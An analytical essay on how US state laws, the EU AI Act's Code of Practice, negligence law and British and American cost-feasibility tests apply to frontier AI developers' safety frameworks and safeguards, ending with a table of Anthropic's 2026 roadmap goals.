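Some of New York's wording is more demanding than California's. New York's act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. Gluck thinks the change from California's "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference, but "in detail" gives the state a basis in the text for rejecting a framework that contains only generalities. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the act.

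Hochul's concern about specificity had merit, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk and the release of a major model may depend on that definition. But courts have long applied undefined standards of reasonableness to doctors, engineers and drivers. The amended law makes it easier for companies to predict what they must do, largely because they write the requirements themselves. Other states have chosen similar tools. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

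### What "appropriate" means in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, and assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

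Most of the chapter's duties depend on the word "appropriate". A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of such models accept as the best method at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

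If every leading developer used a filter that stopped 90% of requests for help with weapons, and researchers had demonstrated a workable one that stopped 99%, a company that had only promised to match its peers could keep the weaker filter. A signatory to the Code probably could not, because the better filter would be at the forefront of the technology even though no competitor had installed it. The definition of the state of the art doesn't mention cost, but a signatory could use the Code's principle of proportionality to argue that the risk didn't justify an extremely expensive filter.

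The Code sets no common numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria, usually as a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The signatory must also justify why using these tiers keeps risk acceptable. It must then leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements in the model after testing, or safeguards that attackers get around.

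If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory may not proceed with development, release or use until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026. A company that has signed the Code can therefore owe a stricter duty in Europe than its main framework suggests.

The chapter is more concrete about security. Each signatory must choose the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and criminal groups. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A reviewer can test a claim that security would stop such attackers much more easily than a claim that it is "strong". A company that skips one of the listed security measures needs an alternative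 that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, so here the Code does take marginal risk into account.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, are both still bound by the Act. A signatory also has to keep records that explain why it relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so regulators can question those specific reasons.

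The duties on new models began to apply in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Only four months have passed since August 2026, too little time for a contested case to go through the EU's courts and settle what "appropriate" means.

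### Negligence asks what a careful developer would have done

Someone harmed by another person's carelessness can claim compensation for negligence. In the United States, the main elements of the claim are a duty of care owed by the defendant, a breach of that duty by taking too little care, an injury for which the law gives compensation, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The duty is broad. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law cited in *Operational Agency*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care.

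Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would argue that a prudent developer would have monitored for such attacks. They would also have to show that monitoring would probably have stopped this one, and that the criminal's own choice did not relieve the developer of responsibility. If nobody had been hurt, the family would have no claim, however careless the developer had been. California, however, can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework even if nobody is hurt.

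Causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove. *Operational Agency* argues that autonomous AI systems make it harder to establish what their developers and users could foresee, because a system given a general goal may choose its own steps and start other AI agents to carry them out. Safety frameworks somewhat weaken the defence that a harm was unforeseeable. For example, a developer that has published a threat model describing attacks on hospitals will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

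In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse.

The injured person also needs evidence, most of which the company holds. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

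### The tugboats without radios

Courts don't judge a company only by what its competitors did, because a whole industry can be careless. The leading American case is The T.J. Hooper, decided in 1932. In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. The tugs' owner argued that tugs did not generally carry receivers.

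Judge Learned Hand rejected it. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what care requires. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the cargoes were valuable. Hand later expressed this kind of comparison between cost and risk as a formula.

The facts were less extreme than the rule suggests, because Hand observed that some tugs already had receivers. AI developers are now in a similar position with safeguards such as Anthropic's bioweapons filters, which some of its rivals have matched. A developer without them could not defend itself merely by pointing to other companies that also lack them. Custom still matters as evidence, because a common practice is usually affordable and a rare one may be rare for good reasons.

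### A company's own rules as evidence

American courts generally agree that breaking an internal rule isn't automatically negligent, but they disagree about whether a jury should hear about the rule. In Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles (1968), California's Supreme Court held that a jury should have heard about a police department's driving rules. It reasoned that a safety rule reflects an organisation's informed judgement that the precaution is feasible without undermining the organisation's work. By that reasoning, a developer's promise of a safeguard is evidence against any later claim that the safeguard was impractical.

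New York's highest court confirmed in Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera (2005) that a company's breach of its own rule is not evidence of negligence when the rule demands more than reasonable care. In Wal-Mart v. Wright (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manuals tended to show what the company regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does and that courts should not discourage this.

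A developer's framework could therefore carry different weight depending on which state's law applies, and much of it would need interpretation. For instance, Anthropic's industry recommendations would be useful to a claimant even though the company doesn't promise to meet them unilaterally.

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, and it leaves other legal remedies intact. Californian courts presume negligence when someone breaks a statute and this injures a person the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. An injured person could therefore argue that the developer breached a safety statute by breaking a promise in its framework. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and sets no standard of care. It's unclear which argument would succeed. If the injured person's did, the developer would have to show that it had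 acted reasonably, and a promise in a framework would count for far more than an ordinary company rule.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues argue that many AI companies were probably already in breach of a duty of care. In the tugboat case, the court asked what was reasonable and not just what was common. The researchers infer that a court could treat voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a description of reasonable care. In a companion document to the framework, NIST suggests that developers plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many companies appeared to have no such plan.

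A modest version of this claim is sound. A claimant can present respected guidance to a court, and a company that has publicly endorsed that guidance will find it harder to call it unreasonable. California's legislature has helped claimants make this argument by describing safety frameworks in SB 53 as "an industry best practice".

The stronger version doesn't follow from the 1932 tugboat case. Hand ruled that custom doesn't settle what is reasonable, so a court can also find that a voluntary standard requires too much or too little. NIST also lets companies apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so a company that omits one suggested action hasn't clearly departed from it. Kierans and colleagues concede that such standards are "not automatically binding", and they rely on the tugboat case rather than any ruling against an AI developer.

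The claimant would also have to show that the missing plan caused the injury. If a model helps someone commit an attack and its developer had no halting plan, the claimant must show that a company with a plan would have used it in time. It is also harder now to argue that companies lack such plans, because the evidence for that dates from 2024, and by December 2025 most of the frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting development. Voluntary standards are better described as evidence that can become important after a disaster than as rules with legal force of their own.

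### Does the law reward vague promises?

The incentive differs from one law to another, and so does the money at stake.

| Source of the duty | Standard | What must be shown | Financial consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework | The developer departed from it, or a document was missing or misleading | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, original text | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" at release | The risk was unreasonable | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
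| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own framework, described "in detail" | Much the same as under SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, followed through the Code | "Appropriate" measures and "acceptable" risk | The measures were unsuitable, or the company's justification fails | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Negligence | Reasonable care | Duty, breach, causation and harm | Compensation for the harm |

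SB 53 gives companies an incentive to be vague. The Attorney General can check whether a company kept a precise promise, but enforcing a promise of "appropriate" measures means arguing about what "appropriate" means. There is also no penalty for an unambitious framework that covers all ten subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate documents for legal compliance, which is consistent with this incentive, although differences between the laws' definitions could also explain it.

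The fines alone are probably too small to have much effect. A company with billions in revenue that expected to break a precise promise four times a year would risk at most $4 million, assuming each lapse counted as one violation. A lawsuit after a catastrophe could cost far more, so a careful company lawyer would worry more about how a broken promise would look to a jury.

Vague wording gives a developer less protection in a negligence case, because the standard comes from outside the company. A developer that promised nothing can still lose if a prudent developer would have had the safeguard it lacked. The claimant can use a rival's detailed framework to show that the safeguard was feasible. A precise promise that the developer kept helps its defence by documenting the care it took. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and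 insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's exposure to liability.

So the risk lies mainly in breaking a strict promise, particularly in California, where the promise may be admissible and the state can also impose a fine. A company unsure whether it can deliver has a reason to promise less, even if trying for more would make the public safer. New York's rule on internal policies reduces that incentive in negligence cases, but it also makes the most ambitious promises useless as evidence. The EU's Code instead requires every signatory to define measurable tiers and justify them, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by being vague.

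## When does cost excuse a developer from a safeguard?

A developer may admit that a missing safeguard would have worked but argue that it would have cost too much. Whether that excuses the developer depends on the legal test. Under the best-known formula in American negligence law, a company can skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent on average. British safety law excuses the company only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. American law on toxic substances at work requires whatever protection is feasible, without weighing the cost against the risk.

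Judges and legislators developed these tests for barges, coal mines and cotton mills. Most AI safety frameworks and laws leave open how much a developer must spend on safeguards, so a court or regulator that has to decide may well start from one of these tests.

### The Hand formula

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal over a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of the barge, the *Anna C*, carelessly, and she drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after her, had left 21 hours before she broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for his absence.

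Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the case of the tugs without radios, wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour. He also said that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden can include a person's freedom as well as money. Because the harbour was busy with wartime traffic, he thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

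Few AI safeguards remove a risk completely, so it makes sense to apply the formula to the *reduction* in probability. If a filter cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.8%, the figure to use is 0.2 percentage points. Using the full 1% would treat the filter as stopping attacks that it would let through.

### Gross disproportion

The British test comes from a claim by a miner's widow, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, a 1911 statute gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner was excused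 only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors to presume that a company will adopt a safeguard, and to accept a refusal only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, whose title abbreviates "as low as reasonably practicable", gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

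Between those extremes, inspectors can use a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than its benefits a safeguard's costs must be before the company may leave it out. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set this factor. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Those figures were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

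HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death at about £1.3 million in 2003 prices and puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. The company is unlikely to have to spend more than ten times the benefit, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000. That seems very little for a plant that could kill 20 people, and it shows that a test weighted towards safety can still require little spending if the disaster is improbable enough.

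Most decisions involve no cost-benefit analysis, because inspectors usually compare the company with recognised good practice. A company can't use such an analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. But HSE warns that a precaution is not reasonably practicable merely because a few organisations have adopted it. Anthropic and some rivals run bioweapons filters, which shows that such filters are possible, but by HSE's reasoning a regulator would still have to evaluate them before expecting every developer to use them.

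Australia has turned the idea into a statutory list. Under its Work Health and Safety Act 2011, what is reasonably practicable depends on all the relevant matters, including:

- how likely the hazard or risk is
- how much harm might result
- what the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether suitable ways of reducing it were available
- the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

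The Act deliberately puts cost last, after an assessment of the risk and of the available ways to reduce it. Under a similar law, a developer would have to explain what it knew about the risk and which safeguards it had looked for before it could use cost as a defence.

### Feasible whatever the balance

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the US government estimated that at least 35,000 current and retired cotton mill workers, one in twelve, had its most disabling form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Textile companies objected that OSHA should have shown a reasonable relationship between the limit's costs and benefits. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981).

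The Occupational Safety and Health Act required OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the Court reasoned that if Congress had wanted a cost-benefit analysis, it would have clearly said so, as it had in other statutes. The Court's main holding, as Justia reproduces it, is that the Act does not *require* such an analysis. OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA, went further in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982). Under its own precedent, it had to weigh all the costs and benefits when deciding whether a control was economically feasible, and it now read the Supreme Court as having ruled that out.

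OSHA applied this test by setting the lowest dust limits it thought the industry could meet. In yarn manufacturing, the companies wanted a limit of 500 micrograms, which would have left 25% of workers with at least a mild form of the disease. OSHA chose 200, which would still have left 13% with it. A union asked for 100, but OSHA refused because the industry did not have the technology to achieve it. For weaving, OSHA allowed 750, partly because dust controls might not be feasible there "even with massive expenditures by the industry".

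Cost still matters under this test. OSHA must first find that the risk is significant, and the protection must be economically as well as technically feasible. Economic feasibility depends mostly on the industry as a whole, rather than on any single company. In Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson (1974), a federal appeals court accepted that a standard could be feasible even if it put out of business some employers who had lagged behind.

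### One safeguard under three tests

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million a year monitoring its model's users for attacks on power grids. The monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points, an expected saving of $20 million a year.

The Hand formula excuses the developer because the monitoring costs $40 million, more than the $20 million in expected harm it would prevent. With a disproportion factor of 3, the British test requires the monitoring unless it costs more than $60 million. The workplace test also requires it if the risk is significant and the industry can bear the cost. The $40 million is 8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, California's cut-off for large frontier developers, and 0.2% for a company with $20 billion.

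The table keeps the cost and the loss fixed and changes only how much the monitoring reduces the yearly chance.

| Reduction in yearly chance (percentage points) | Expected saving | Cost divided by saving | Hand formula | British test, factor of 3 | British test, factor of 10 | US workplace test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2 million | 20 | Excused | Excused | Excused | Required if feasible |
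| 0.05 | $5 million | 8 | Excused | Excused | Required | Required if feasible |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 4 | Excused | Excused | Required | Required if feasible |
| 0.2 | $20 million | 2 | Excused | Required | Required | Required if feasible |
| 0.5 | $50 million | 0.8 | Required | Required | Required | Required if feasible |
| 2 | $200 million | 0.2 | Required | Required | Required | Required if feasible |

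The verdict changes at 0.4 points under the Hand formula, at about 0.13 points with a factor of 3, and at 0.04 points with a factor of 10. Under the workplace test, the developer in the top row must spend $40 million to save $2 million. The usual objection to ignoring the balance of costs and benefits is that it can require this kind of spending.

The choice of test may matter less than the choice of estimate. Moving from the Hand formula to a factor of 10 multiplies what a developer may have to spend by ten, but the reductions in the table differ by a factor of a hundred. Nobody has records of AI-assisted attacks on power grids from which to estimate their frequency, so one competent expert might believe the top row and another the bottom row. They would then disagree about the verdict under every test that uses the estimate.

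Under HSE's approach, a company that wants to reject a safeguard on cost usually has to vary its assumptions and show that its conclusion still holds. HSE notes in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, the case against the safeguard isn't compelling, unless the company has already used the extreme value in its calculation.

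In the row for 0.1 points, the cost is four times the saving, which excuses the developer if the threshold is a factor of 3. But if the true reduction could be three times larger, the ratio could fall to 1.3, and the developer would no longer be excused. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer would need a ratio above 30 to reject the monitoring with confidence, and no row in the table reaches that. So the more uncertain the risk, the closer the British test comes to requiring whatever is feasible.

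The tests also differ when a developer can choose among several safeguards. Suppose a simpler filter costs $10 million and cuts the yearly chance by 0.15 points, reducing expected harm by $15 million. The Hand formula requires the filter but not the full monitoring, because the extra $30 million would reduce expected harm by only another $5 million. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the developer to choose the one that leaves the least risk, excluding any whose cost is grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, that is the full monitoring.

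But if the developer had installed the filter last year, the present situation would include it. The full monitoring would cost an extra $30 million to save $5 million, and that ratio of 6 would give the developer an excuse not to add it. A regulator applying the British test to AI would need to watch for companies that adopt a cheap safeguard early to make the better one look disproportionate.

### Does the British test solve the problem of unbounded loss?

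In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want AI developers to borrow more from established safety engineering, including the British ALARP test. They raise a problem that makers of aircraft and chemical plants seldom face. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm would appear infinitely severe, and a developer could justify any expense to reduce the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might choose to deploy a system once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

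The arithmetic doesn't support this. The British test requires a safeguard if its cost is no more than D × r × L, where D is the disproportion factor, r is the reduction in probability and L is the loss. If L is infinite, so is the product, however small r is, and no cost can be disproportionate to it. If L is finite but enormous, the test demands even more than the Hand formula, because it multiplies r × L by D.

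Putting a finite price on human extinction doesn't help much in deciding what a safeguard is worth. At HSE's 2003 value for a life, the deaths of eight billion people would come to about £10.7 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth about £10.7 million a year, and one that cut it by one in a million about £10.7 billion. Testing a model can't show which of those reductions a safeguard achieves. The £10.7 quadrillion also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

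A better defence of the proposal is that gross disproportion is a matter of judgement and was never meant to be calculated by multiplication. Asquith spoke of a risk that is insignificant in relation to the sacrifice, and HSE doesn't expect companies to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. A court could disregard a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be sensible, but it avoids the problem by ignoring small probabilities, and someone still has to decide how small a probability must be to ignore. HSE also says that whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake should be considered depends on its consequences, so the most extreme harms would still have to be considered even when they are very unlikely.

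Other industries commonly deal with the worst outcomes by combining the cost test with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). If the limit is a probability of a described event, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a pandemic, nobody has to put a monetary value on the event to apply it.

Regulators disagree widely about where to set such limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some limits also tighten steeply as the death toll rises. A Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for ten deaths, and the permitted chance falls with the square of the number of deaths. Extended to ten million deaths, the rule would allow a yearly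 chance of one in 100 quadrillion, and no evidence about an AI model could show that the model met that limit.

The upper limit is also needed because the British test governs how a company carries on its business and rarely stops the business altogether. HSE accepts that if a company can't achieve the essence of its business without a particular design, inspectors can't reject that design to stop the business, although it expects such cases to be rare. A developer could argue that training ever more capable models is the essence of its business. Inspectors could then demand better safeguards for the training, but a duty to pause would have to come from the upper limit.

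The test works much better for losses that people can count and price. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied it to an AI tool that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, the tool passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. They priced a manual inspection at £350, repairs at between £500 and £3,000, and a serious failure at roughly £50,000 in most cases and far more in some. They used these prices to work out when it was best to let the tool decide and when to send its more alarming findings to a human inspector.

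Their calculation picks the approach with the lowest expected cost, so it treats a pound spent on inspection as equal to a pound of expected loss, which is closer to the Hand formula than to gross disproportion. The calculation also depends on knowing how often the tool fails, which the researchers could estimate because they had hundreds of welds with known defects. Developers can test a misuse filter in a similar way on thousands of prepared requests, but they can't learn from those results how many real attackers will try, or how many would have succeeded anyway.

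The British test is therefore a reasonable standard for serious but bounded harms, such as a $10 billion cyberattack, and for deciding between safeguards. Its presumption in favour of the safeguard also suits a field with so much uncertainty. For extinction and similar risks, it needs a separate limit set by someone other than the developer. The test also wouldn't give developers much certainty. Britain's nuclear industry has decades of experience with it, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* still recognises that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects.

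### Which costs count?

A developer has to decide what to include in a cost figure like the $40 million in the example. Of the three approaches, HSE's has the most detailed rules. A company can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, training staff to use it, and any production lost as a direct result. For an AI developer, this would include engineers' salaries and the computing power that a filter uses on every request. The company can count only what the safeguard needs, with "no gold plating", and must subtract any savings.

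Security measures could save a developer a lot of money, because protecting a model's weights from terrorists also protects them from commercial rivals. If a $40 million security programme prevented $25 million a year in expected commercial losses, its net cost would be $15 million. If it also saved the public an expected $20 million, even the Hand formula would require it.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. HSE distinguishes between lost and postponed production. An oil company that stops a platform for safety work still has the oil, so it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income as a cost. Suppose a two-month delay to an AI model postpones $200 million in profit. If the developer's later models also slip by two months, it may earn that money about a year later, and at HSE's minimum discount rate of 3.5% the delay costs about $7 million. If the next model arrives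 on its original date and replaces this one, the developer loses the full $200 million. Developers have an incentive to claim the larger loss, so a reviewer would want to check whether the release schedule really is fixed.

The public also loses something when a useful model arrives late. Researchers might have used it to find a drug sooner, for example. Under HSE's rules, a company can't count this loss because it can count only its own costs. American negligence law allows more consideration of this loss, since the second edition of the Restatement of Torts weighs a risk against the usefulness of the conduct that creates it.

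Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits to society in setting the limit on risk, with greater benefits justifying a higher limit. This seems better than letting a developer cite those benefits later as a reason to skip a particular safeguard. Nearly every safeguard delays something useful, and the developer would be estimating the value of its own product. Revenue is a poor guide to that value because, as Koessler and colleagues note, it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

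In Britain, being unable to pay for a safeguard doesn't excuse a company from it. HSE disregards a company's size and finances, and whether a particular project would remain viable, so that competitors are held to the same standard. If the $40 million monitoring is reasonably practicable for a large developer, a small one with an equally dangerous model can't avoid it by saying it lacks the money. The American workplace test leads to much the same result because it is based on what the industry as a whole can afford.

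### Ground lost to rivals

Some of the cost of a safeguard may come from what competitors do. A developer that delays a release could lose customers, investors and researchers to a company that doesn't. There are good arguments for and against counting that loss when deciding whether cost excuses the developer from the safeguard.

The simplest argument for counting a competitive loss as a cost is that the loss is real. HSE can insist on a level playing field because every company in Britain has the same legal duty, so a safeguard shouldn't put a careful company far behind its domestic rivals. But frontier developers compete across borders, and many of their safety commitments are voluntary. Even under the American workplace test, the court in the 1974 case said that OSHA could consider whether a standard would leave the whole industry unable to compete with imports.

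The other argument in favour is that safety may suffer if careful developers fall behind, because careless ones may gain users and influence. This is part of Anthropic's case against pausing alone. When a precaution moves a risk instead of removing it, HSE's rule is to count the moved risk against the precaution's benefit. For example, if a factory fan blows fumes out of the workshop and into the street, the added risk to the public reduces the benefit of the fan.

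Suppose the monitoring in the earlier example cuts the developer's own risk by 0.2 points but drives some attackers to a rival with weaker safeguards, which adds 0.15 points of risk. The net reduction is 0.05 points, worth $5 million. The $40 million cost is now eight times the benefit, so a developer with a disproportion factor of 3 has an excuse it didn't have before.

But the comparison with the fan is imperfect, because the factory blows the fumes into the street itself, while a rival makes its own decisions about its safeguards. HSE also limits the assessment to risks that a company can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the conduct of its business. A British court might therefore hold that the rival is responsible for the risk it creates.

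The case against counting lost business is that it can excuse developers from a safeguard they would have no excuse to skip if they all adopted it. For example, two developers could each adopt the $40 million monitoring and save the public $20 million a year. If only one adopts it, that company also loses $60 million in profit as customers move to the other. Each developer therefore counts a cost of $100 million, which is five times the benefit. With a factor of 3, both have an excuse and neither adopts the monitoring. If both had adopted it, neither would have lost customers, and the cost would have been only twice the benefit, too low to excuse either of them.

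Most of that $60 million isn't a loss to society, because the rival earns it. Counting it would also bring back the defence that failed in the case of the tugs without radios, since a company could argue that a safeguard was too expensive because nobody else had it. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in letting companies include the expected risk from competitors' systems when they measure the risk from their own. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

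On balance, a developer should not be able to count lost customers, market share or investment as costs of a safeguard. HSE's checklist doesn't require companies to consider the customers and market share they might lose after a major accident, so it would be odd to let them count the same losses as a cost of preventing one. But if a safeguard would send attackers to a careless rival, people could die as a result, so that risk belongs in the estimate of how much the safeguard reduces risk. The developer should have to identify the rival and explain why attackers would switch. A general claim that somebody else would build the model anyway doesn't show that a particular safeguard costs too much.

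## How do time and available information limit what can be expected?

An affordable safeguard may still be missing when a model needs it, because the engineers have not finished it or because nobody at the company realised the model was that dangerous. Either reason can be a fair excuse, depending mostly on what the developer did in the months beforehand.

### Impossible or just not ready

A company that calls a safeguard infeasible may mean that nobody knows how to build it, or only that its own engineers haven't built it yet. The strictest security for model weights comes close to being infeasible for everyone. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's view that SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A reviewer couldn't fault a developer for lacking SL5 today, but could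 ask whether it had sought that help and started on the parts it could do alone.

Parts of a measure can also be feasible when the whole is not. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, which cut computers off from the outside world to prevent theft, were feasible in the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, looked into the systems that would take longest to change, and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". The two statements don't conflict, because isolating the computers that run finished models is a much smaller job than isolating all research. But a reviewer who applied the May statement to every form of isolation would have excused the company from steps that were within reach.

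If a safeguard is possible but unfinished, a reviewer needs to know its lead time, which is the time between deciding to build it and having it work. Suppose a monitoring system takes nine months to build and the model that needs it will be ready in December, so the developer has to start by March. If tests in January showed the previous model nearing the threshold, the developer had eleven months and can't use lack of time as an excuse. If the first sign came in June, nobody could have finished by December, and the reviewer should look at what the developer did from June onwards.

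American negligence law similarly makes allowances for someone who has to act in a sudden emergency, but that person is still liable for any earlier carelessness that caused the emergency.

Faster AI development leaves less time between a warning and the danger it signals. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a gain in capability that used to take twelve months now takes six, a safeguard that takes nine months to build will be three months late, when before it would have been ready in time. A developer that knows its pace has doubled should therefore start work on safeguards at a lower level of capability.

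Lead times can also shrink, so an estimate from a year ago may be far too long today. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on an automated system that looks for ways past the company's bioweapons filters. The company compared the system with its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty had taken weeks or months.

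While the permanent safeguard is being built, a developer can usually use a cruder one, such as offering the model only to vetted customers or blocking a whole field of biology instead of just the dangerous questions. These measures are quick to introduce, and their main drawback is that they make the model less useful. If a filter won't be ready until spring, that explains why it is missing in December, but not why the model was released without restrictions.

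Some interim arrangements let people use a model before the checks on it are complete. Under a goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026, the company planned to audit new internal models for signs of misalignment, but it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within "a reasonable period of time". Because that phrase sets no fixed end date, a temporary permission could last for most of a model's useful life.

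### Goals that are public but not binding

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a useful public record of how long one developer expects its safety work to take. It lists goals that the company wants to be ambitious yet achievable. Each goal has a target date, and for many of them Anthropic also stated how confident it was. The company hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function", making departments do work they might otherwise put off for commercial reasons. The table covers five goals that Anthropic closed between July and October 2026.

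| Goal | Target date | Result, as graded by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of AI research under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for checking which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for managing risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled by a policy framework, as recorded on 8 July |
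| Systematic checks that Claude, its model, follows the company's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Internal attack testing that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

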